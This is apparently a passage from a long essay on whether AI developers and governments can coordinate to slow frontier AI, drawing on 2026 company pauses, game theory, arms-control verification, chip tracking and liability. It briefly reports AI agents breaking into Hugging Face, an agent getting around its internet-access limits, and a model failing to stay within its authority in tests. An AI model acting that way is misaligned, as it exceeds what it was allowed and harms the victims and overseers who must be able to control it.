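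The releases continued in the autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Google two new models. Anthropic went public the same day. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This spending is weaker evidence of a race than the releases are, because the data centres it pays for can also run existing models for paying customers, even during a pause in training.

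### Who slowed down, and why?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if everyone else joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said he would prefer to go slower, but he doubted that rivals abroad would agree. In June, Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down. Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that companies would be strongly tempted to cheat, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

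That summer, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it did not commit them to anything. The number of signatures is more informative, since it shows that worry about the race was common among employees of the companies taking part in it.

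Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the July break-in at Hugging Face as proof that existing safeguards were inadequate. Under his plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each company with the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards, and governments would eventually seek a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, joined the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

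By then, OpenAI had already paused some of its training because of the break-in. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra within eight weeks of that report.

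On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had already done. The company had delayed training its next model from November to January and would wait longer if security and alignment had not improved enough. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that more than 100 extra employees had moved to safety-related work and that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

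| Step in 2026 | Did it depend on other companies? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised promise to pause (February) | Yes, it requires a significant lead | A change in the policy environment, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI's training pauses (summer) | No | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| Amodei's proposal to coordinate (September) | Yes | The break-in and AI's growing role in its own development |
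| OpenAI's second training pause (September) | No | An agent that got around internet limits |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic's training delay (November) | No | No particular incident, by Amodei's account |

None of the companies in the table slowed down because a rival had. Altman did promise to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to admit them in at least some form. But evaluators can work inside a company without slowing it down.

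Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called his company's delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post that gives a lot of space to his critics, he reasoned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a company's lead over the next American one and between 12 and 23 percent of its lead over the Chinese. That is a real sacrifice if rivals keep going and Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

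On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different approach, a shared limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit only after proving their safeguards. A common limit might help companies cooperate, as a known threshold helped Barrett and Dannenberg's students, but they would first have to agree on how to measure intelligence greater than a human's.

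### What governments have done

President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. On 29 September, he and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which the companies agreed to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

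Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large and that safe AI is possible. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in January. If he only doubted that others would join, a pause would be infeasible but still desirable. His current position is closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, where firms advance only as fast as safety research does.

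China's leaders also say they want AI to be safe, but they talk more about access to it. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, called for a balance between development and security, and warned against a few countries and companies controlling the technology. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names may be unimportant, or it may reflect different worries. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth has less reason to hold back on developing it.

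Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that both governments had so far refused to do so through regulation. Jeremie Harris, who advises American officials on AI risk, told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to act only after an AI disaster kills many people, and says that the United States could not yet confirm that China had stopped. If he is right, the two countries will hold back only if the first such disaster is small enough for them to learn from it.

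The American debate also tends to confuse a unilateral pause with a joint one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes a pause that America and China would both join and could verify. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused alone. That is a good objection to a unilateral pause, but it doesn't apply to an agreement under which America would resume as soon as China broke it.

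### Should a careful company stop alone?

Around the start of November, Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that companies, countries and employees who fear AI should stop building it whatever anyone else does. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi quotes Alexander's definition and goes through his argument.

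Alexander divides strategies into a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and everything else, which he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about safety race to build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

He would prefer a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen, so he places most of his hope in Plan C, which needs careful people at the front of the race. If they resign or persuade their companies to stop, they leave the lead to people who worry less. He also thinks that stopping alone would make a global pause less likely. In his view, resigning or stopping alone makes sense only to someone who believes, for instance, that Plan C is almost bound to fail or that building such a technology is wrong whatever the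 consequences.

How much a unilateral stop must raise the chance of a global pause depends on how good the fallback, Plan C, is. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would prevent catastrophe 95 percent of the time, while Plan C would do so 75 percent of the time. Humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 77 percent. If a unilateral stop by the careful companies cut Plan C's chance of success to 65 percent, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 40 percent to break even. Someone who thinks Plan C has only a 20 percent chance of success, falling to 10 percent after a stop, would need the chance of a global pause to rise only to about 21 percent.

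Alexander is optimistic about Plan C. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of his plan would work more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect that one side could solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful employee left, but he doubts a few more resignations would harm it much and thinks they obviously help to raise the alarm.

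Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had picked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

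The company would also define the pause itself, so it could fit the terms to its existing teams. This is much easier than negotiating a definition with every competitor, and the company could offer to adapt and tighten the terms with others later.

Irving also disputed Alexander's assumption that a promise to pause if others do is easier to get from a company than an actual pause. Irving argued that keeping such a promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which they are bad at. For example, if Google stopped its largest training runs but continued small experiments, OpenAI would have to decide whether its condition had been met. Two companies that each promised to pause once the other did could also both wait forever.

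In the earlier table, with a 20 percent danger, a mutual pause is worth 0 to each player, a race −18 and pausing alone −26. Compared with racing, a company that stops for good gains 18 if its rival also stops and loses 8 if the rival keeps going, so it needs to be at least 31 percent confident that the rival will follow. If it tries a pause and resumes training early enough to lose only 2 when the rival keeps going, 10 percent confidence is enough.

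A trial pause might even work in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 5 percent danger, a rival would gain 5 units by building alone. But if it expects the first company to start again soon, it cannot keep that advantage, so it is choosing between a mutual pause worth 0 and a race worth −4.5. This works only if the first company finds out in time that its rival has carried on. A rival that could hide its training runs would do best to announce a pause and keep working.

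Irving's plan also avoids much of the problem that the economics blogger Decker (2026) raised in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker thinks that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the firms behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is a serious problem for an open-ended stop. In a trial of a few weeks, a leader would lose only part of its lead, although the losses would add up over repeated trials.

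Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wrote that in practice it amounts to the openly domineering plan of accelerating so that the good side wins. A Chinese company that trusted itself more than Anthropic could make the same argument as Alexander. The same problem arises in Tan's model when each player thinks it is the more careful one.

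In his reply to Buterin, quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to agree. He and Irving both want restraint that spreads from one company to another. Irving would have a company start now, at some sacrifice, while Alexander would have it keep its lead until the danger is closer. Waiting would give companies a better idea of how large the danger is, but they would then have to negotiate when a lead is most valuable.

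### Other motives for slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, added that Amodei does not say who would control the regulators.

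Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, whatever Amodei's motives are. A $20 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. But parts of the plan don't fit the charge that Anthropic only wants protection from competitors. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build the next one would most affect the leading companies. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to preserve fifty sets of rules.

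A simpler explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that, after its agents attacked another company, it faced possible lawsuits and investigations and needed to find out what had gone wrong. Almost any firm would pause in that position, even one with no competitors. Part of Anthropic's delay may also be self-interested. One of its aims is to make the new model's weights, or trained parameters, harder to steal. A company whose weights are stolen also loses its lead, so six weeks spent on security may protect Anthropic's position as well as the public.

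Publicity could explain the essays better than it explains the delays. Warnings about a product's power can impress investors, and Amodei's first essay came two months before Anthropic sold its shares, but the company announced the delay eleven days after the sale. A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. Where this works, a company regains some of what it loses by being cautious, and its rivals have a selfish reason to copy it. Zvi objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, which encourages the others to race.

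A company can have all of these motives at once. Which one came first matters less for predicting what companies will do than whether they would keep holding back once the lawsuits and security repairs were finished and the good publicity had faded.

### Models that anyone can download

An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not bind the firms, many of them Chinese, that publish their models' weights. How much the leaders could achieve without them depends on how those firms make progress. Suppose that a dangerous capability lies six months beyond today's frontier, and that open models are four months behind, roughly the gap Mozilla estimated in September. If the leaders stopped today and did not resume, the capability would arrive as follows:

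| What happens | First dangerous model anywhere | First one that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Leaders pause and open developers keep their pace | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Leaders pause and open developers slow to half pace once they catch up | Month 16 | Month 16 |
| Leaders pause and open developers cannot get further without them | Not during the pause | Not during the pause |

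In the second row, the world gains four months, but anybody can run and modify the first dangerous model. The last row describes developers who depend entirely on distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Some Americans call the Chinese laboratories "distillation attackers" for doing this. A pause by the leaders would slow the followers too if these Americans are right about how much the laboratories copy, but it would mostly change who builds the first dangerous model if the followers could have made the same discoveries themselves. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but nobody can tell where until the leaders pause.

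When a leader delays training, its followers catch up, but when it trains a model and keeps it private, its lead grows because they have nothing new to distil. Anthropic has delayed training and, according to Freedom Bunker, has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse.

Keeping a model private protects it only if the company's computers are secure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would like to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. But he warns in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its deployment, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. Pausing just before building such a system therefore requires less security than pausing just after, which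 is a drawback for Plan C because it pauses as late as possible.

Open developers may not want to join. Buterin sympathises with them, partly because someone who expects AI to be another industrial revolution, and not the end of the world, will naturally think that all of humanity should share it. Exempting their smaller models from regulation, as Sacks's argument suggests, would spare these developers the cost, but it would also exempt the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove.

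### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Most of this evidence fits both games. In either game, a player races if its rival races, so the November releases do not show which game is being played. Players in either game also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so they would ask for a binding law in both cases.

Leaders can also easily say "I would pause if the others did" without meaning it. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to say this, since it does best if the others believe it and stop while it continues. For example, if 95 percent of leaders in a stag hunt would say it, and 80 percent of those in a prisoner's dilemma, hearing it should raise the estimated probability of a stag hunt only from 50 to 54 percent.

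A company that is confident its rivals have stopped, and that nobody would punish it for continuing, will stop too only if the race is a stag hunt. A fair test of whether it is one would therefore need a pause that rivals could verify, that lasted long enough to be worth exploiting, and that carried no threat to resume as soon as someone exploited it.

No pause in 2026 met those conditions. OpenAI's lasted for weeks, and its rivals had only its word about what had stopped. They also knew that it was repairing its security and planned to resume. Anthropic's delay is a slightly better test, because Amodei announced its length in advance and no accident forced it. If OpenAI or Google delayed a comparable training run before the end of January, without an incident of its own or a government order, that would be some evidence for a stag hunt. If a rival sped up to take advantage of the delay,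 that would be evidence against one.

If they carry on as before, it will be harder to tell whether they wanted to cooperate. They may not believe in the delay, or may think six weeks too short to matter. Their lawyers may also have advised against a joint response. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output.

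Insiders' accounts of the temptation to race suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Clark and Favaro described an enormous incentive to defect, and Amodei wrote that only a law could make everyone comply. But they were describing other companies as well as their own, and some of those companies may be playing a different game. If victory is worth 10 and disaster −90, the dividing line between the games is a 10 percent chance of disaster. Christiano puts the chance at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can, while Decker sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years, which puts the near-term danger far below the line. Outsiders don't know which of these estimates the directors of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would accept.

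## Which agreements and rules could change the incentives?

A rule can restrain a race only by changing what somebody gains, loses or expects. It can reduce the gain from racing alone (T in the earlier notation) or the loss from holding back alone (S). It can also make cheating easier to detect or leave fewer people able to act.

In the earlier example with a 5 percent chance of disaster, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma over building superintelligence. A treaty could add an expected penalty for building, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. It could also offer guarantees to a side that pauses alone, such as defense by allies or a share in the technology.

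| Remedy | T, build alone | R, both pause | P, both build | S, pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Expected penalty of 6 | −1 | 0 | −10.5 | −14 | Stag hunt |
| Guarantee worth 10 | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −4 | Chicken |
| Expected penalty of 6 and guarantee worth 4 | −1 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 | Harmony |

The penalty alone removes the temptation to cheat, but rivals that distrust each other may still race. The guarantee protects a side that pauses, but without the penalty the other side can still exploit the pause. With both, each side prefers to pause whatever the other does. Without the guarantee, the expected penalty would have to exceed 9.5 to achieve this. If violations are detected 60 percent of the time, an expected penalty of 6 requires an actual penalty of 10.

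### How much can a state show its rival?

States often refuse inspections that would make cheating easier to detect, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the refusals in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state could arm secretly, while the other monitors it and can respond with war or an arms build-up. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's defences that the other would rather attack than keep the deal. If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether the state was cheating, the two states in the model could always agree on enough of them, however tempting it was to cheat.

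Without inspections, the monitoring state has only its spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]U ≥ δλG − k.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ is the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- U is what the two states save by avoiding conflict.
- G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if the deal collapsed.
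- k is the cost of a year's attempt.
- δ is the discount factor.

The left side is the reward that a cheating state expects to lose, either because monitors catch it or because its new weapons become visible. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose everything at stake is worth 10 units. Without a deal, the monitoring state would attack, leaving itself with 5 and its rival with 3, so a deal saves the other 2. New weapons would raise the rival's payoff from 3 to 7.5. If λ is 30 percent, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, monitoring must expose at least 46 percent of attempts.

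Inspections would catch more cheating, but they might also show the monitoring state where to strike. In this example, if its payoff from attacking rises above about 5.8, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. Assume that whatever it gains in a war, its rival loses:

| Monitoring | Attempts exposed | Monitoring state's payoff from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites | 30% | 5.0 | No deal, because cheating pays |
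| Visits to agreed sites | 65% | 5.5 | A deal is possible |
| Access anywhere at any time | 95% | 6.5 | No deal, because inspections reveal too much |

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without them. The powers did limit large warships, because spies could check those without inspections. The arms races in these cases and the Cold War account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure includes any arming that was not caused by the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military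 security.

Detection also deters nobody unless it has consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. If the monitoring state in the example ignored half of the attempts it discovered, it would have to discover 91 percent of all attempts, instead of 46 percent, to deter them equally well.

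A state can also withdraw its cooperation. In 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that verification matters only once both sides are willing in principle to make a deal. Political upheaval sometimes creates that willingness. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

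### When a weapon looks like an ordinary product

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapons technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

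| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

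Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites.

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. But this pattern comes from only five technologies, which they classified themselves, and rival states also had other reasons for not reaching agreements.

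In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, because checking an advanced model could expose its algorithms, training data and military uses. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by requiring military systems to run on distinct hardware. This could make AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about a civilian laboratory that loses control of its own system.

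### Counting chips

A treaty could avoid exposing many of these secrets by monitoring hardware. Vaynman and Volpe's comparison doesn't show whether that would work, because they left out components such as microprocessors. They expected most of the technologies they left out to fall in the dead zone, but also thought states had little to gain from limiting them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking AI chips instead of inspecting every large data centre. There are hundreds or thousands of such centres, and some run classified government networks. More than 80 percent of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so most inspections would find no AI chips.

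Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear material. Inspectors can check a ban on producing it by monitoring a few large, slow plants. To check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they would have to search many military bases for small, quick operations. Chips resemble nuclear material in this respect, but they have many legitimate uses, so inspectors would still need to know what the chips were computing.

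A full pause in AI development would be easier to check than a limit on its speed, because inspectors can see that a machine is switched off without learning anything about its software. But switching off the machines that serve existing customers would be very expensive, and if a treaty let them run, inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training a new model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find hidden computing sites, including inspections, suppliers' records, cameras, checks of building designs, and satellite images. If each of these five had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a site, together they would expose it 92 percent of the time. Several imperfect checks could therefore replace a single check that is too intrusive. But developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. If that defeated three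 of the five checks, the chance would drop to 64 percent. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still work.

### Why are there only nine nuclear powers?

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them in 1963, and nine have them today. South Africa also built a few bombs but later dismantled them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

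The scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium made this bargain enforceable. In 1974, India tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict such sales.

States could tolerate nuclear inspections because inspectors learn little about a country's other forces from its nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe describe how West German officials in 1967 worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but the officials did not mention wider military risks. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

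American security guarantees made it safer for allies such as West Germany and Japan to go without nuclear weapons. Because South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, Washington could threaten to withdraw it when it pressed them in the 1970s to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

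*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) recommends a similar bargain for autonomous weapons. A few states would keep the technology and have an interest in denying it to others, while states that gave it up would receive security guarantees. Trager thinks a complete ban is unlikely because arms control rarely limits the powerful. In 1946, the American Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept the strict monitoring and sanctions it required.

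It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to the gap between the number of nuclear states Kennedy feared and today's total. Some governments may never have wanted a bomb, and Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a forecast. Trager notes that critics blame the sharing of peaceful nuclear technology for some weapons programmes. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence of the treaty's effect, because both had begun pursuing nuclear weapons and stopped under pressure.

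Inspections do not always protect a state from attack. Iran is a member of the treaty, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there, including some that IAEA inspectors had visited. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency the following month.

AI chips are scarce too, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Controls on chips could keep a dangerous model from being built. They would be much less useful after somebody published the model, because it can be copied any number of times, while each new bomb needs more plutonium.

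### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave countries reasons to join. It limited ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could keep making them cheaply and still benefit as others protected the ozone layer. To discourage this, the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. It also gave poorer countries extra time, and later money, to switch to alternatives. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

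Suppose a country saves 3 units by staying out, but loses 10 units multiplied by the share of other countries that have joined. If 20 percent have joined, it loses only 2 units and does better to stay out, but at 40 percent it loses 4 and does better to join. The tipping point is 30 percent, and each new member beyond that further increases the loss from staying out. The trade rules thus turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. The protocol also took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so the first to sign did not risk acting alone.

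Countries that joined an AI treaty could likewise refuse to sell advanced chips to those that did not. The threat would be weaker against China than against most countries because the United States already restricts chip sales there. Washington could instead offer China access as a reward, but more chips might also help China race if it later broke the deal. The ozone treaty was also easier because chemical companies could sell substitutes and no government expected refrigerants to give it power over its rivals.

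### When would regulation do more harm than good?

Safety rules can also slow down work that was already safe enough. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the model behind the online race experiment to find out when this happens. In this model, unsafe teams develop a technology s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. Teams tend to copy strategies that earn more.

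When the prize is close, it matters far more than anything a team earns along the way. The teams as a group are then better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s,

but copying leads them to safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two limits, teams cut corners although all would gain from being careful, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, two competing teams are careful anyway. Below 33 percent, rules would only delay a benefit. With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range.

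A 33 percent chance of failure sounds far too high for a dangerous technology because the model counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also did the public harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, safety would be better for society whenever the chance of disaster was above about 3 percent.

When the prize is far off, each round's earnings matter more, and strict monitoring can make teams too careful. Under the paper's assumptions about costs and profits, if outsiders catch unsafe work half the time, teams prefer safety at any level of risk. Yet when the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, they would earn more if they all took risks. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring, but only if the public is not at risk.

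In that model, every team is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates networks in which a few teams have many more connections than others. Unsafe development was less common in these networks, and the results suggest that regulating a few influential teams could change how the rest behave. This supports concentrating rules on the largest AI companies, provided that smaller ones follow their example.

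### The price of computing power

A government could also tax AI chips or subsidise companies that need them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled firms that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Let α measure how quickly safety improves with computing power, and β how quickly performance does. A third number, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If the firms are identical, expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only when

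θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a firm with 9-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster doubles its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to about 7.6 to 1, so a tax that discouraged the expansion would help. If θ is 0.5, they improve to about 10.7 to 1, and the tax would do harm. Nobody knows the value of θ for the most advanced AI.

A subsidy to one firm can push the risk close to zero if it is so large that rivals can no longer compete, because the favoured firm then has enough computing power to win while still being careful. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to a slightly more safety-conscious firm, because rivals may neglect safety to keep up. This is a potential problem for Scott Alexander's Plan C, since giving careful companies a modest lead might be worse than giving them none.

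Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by calculating many cases but did not prove them in general. They also assume that the leader wants only to win. A company that valued more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on capability.

### Could companies make a deal themselves?

Each of the five companies in the first example gets a payoff of −2 if all cut their safeguards and 0 if none do. They could sign a pact that takes effect only when all five have joined. Signing would then be safe, because no company would be bound while another remained free. This avoids the problem Geoffrey Irving described, in which each company promises to act once the others do, so they all wait forever.

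Requiring all five signatures also gives every company a veto. A pact among four would leave each member at −1, which is still better than −2. But the fifth company would get +2 by staying out, so each would prefer to be the fifth. If an outsider lost more than 2 units because governments and other customers bought only from members, the fifth would do better to join. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to accept shared standards for reasons like this. Members would also need auditors, because each could still gain 2 units by cheating. If audits caught half of the cheats, the fine would have to be above 4 units to deter cheating.

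The antitrust objection to such pacts is serious because companies that agree to release fewer products can charge more for the ones they already sell, so a safety pause could hide a cartel. American courts are generally more willing to weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard than to excuse a bare agreement to restrict output. Companies could therefore agree on tests with less legal risk than on release dates, but tests would not slow companies that pass them. Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust rules, or it could impose the same limits by statute, which would also bind American companies that refused to sign.

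Liability changes the incentives without any agreement. In the first example, cutting safeguards earns a company 3 units and costs it 1 in expected losses, while the public loses 100. Suppose the company had to compensate the public and could pay up to 250 units after a disaster. Cutting safeguards raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point, so it would cost the company another 2.5 units. The total of 3.5 would exceed the 3 it earns, and it would keep its safeguards. If it could pay only 150 units, the total would be 2.5 and it would cut them.

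The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for small companies and for the largest disasters, and it disappears if nobody survives to sue. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay in advance, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. Liability should work better for limited harm such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where a court could identify the victim and the company could afford to pay.

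### A few rivals or a million strangers

Treaties, audits and lawsuits work only if someone knows who the actors are. They also become less reliable as the number of actors grows. If each of five companies independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping a pact for a year, the chance that all five keep it is about 95 percent. With 500 laboratories, it falls below 1 percent. Penalties may not deter an attacker who expects to die, and a guarantee of safety won't influence someone who was never afraid of a rival.

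Controls on scarce materials can work in both cases, because a person without plutonium or highly enriched uranium cannot build a nuclear bomb, whatever their motives. Controls on advanced chips could also limit large training runs, as long as those runs need thousands of chips. If everything an attacker needs is cheap or already public, the main remaining options are better defences and the preventive policing that Bostrom described. Agreements among the leading AI developers would therefore achieve the most before a dangerous capability reaches models that anyone can download.

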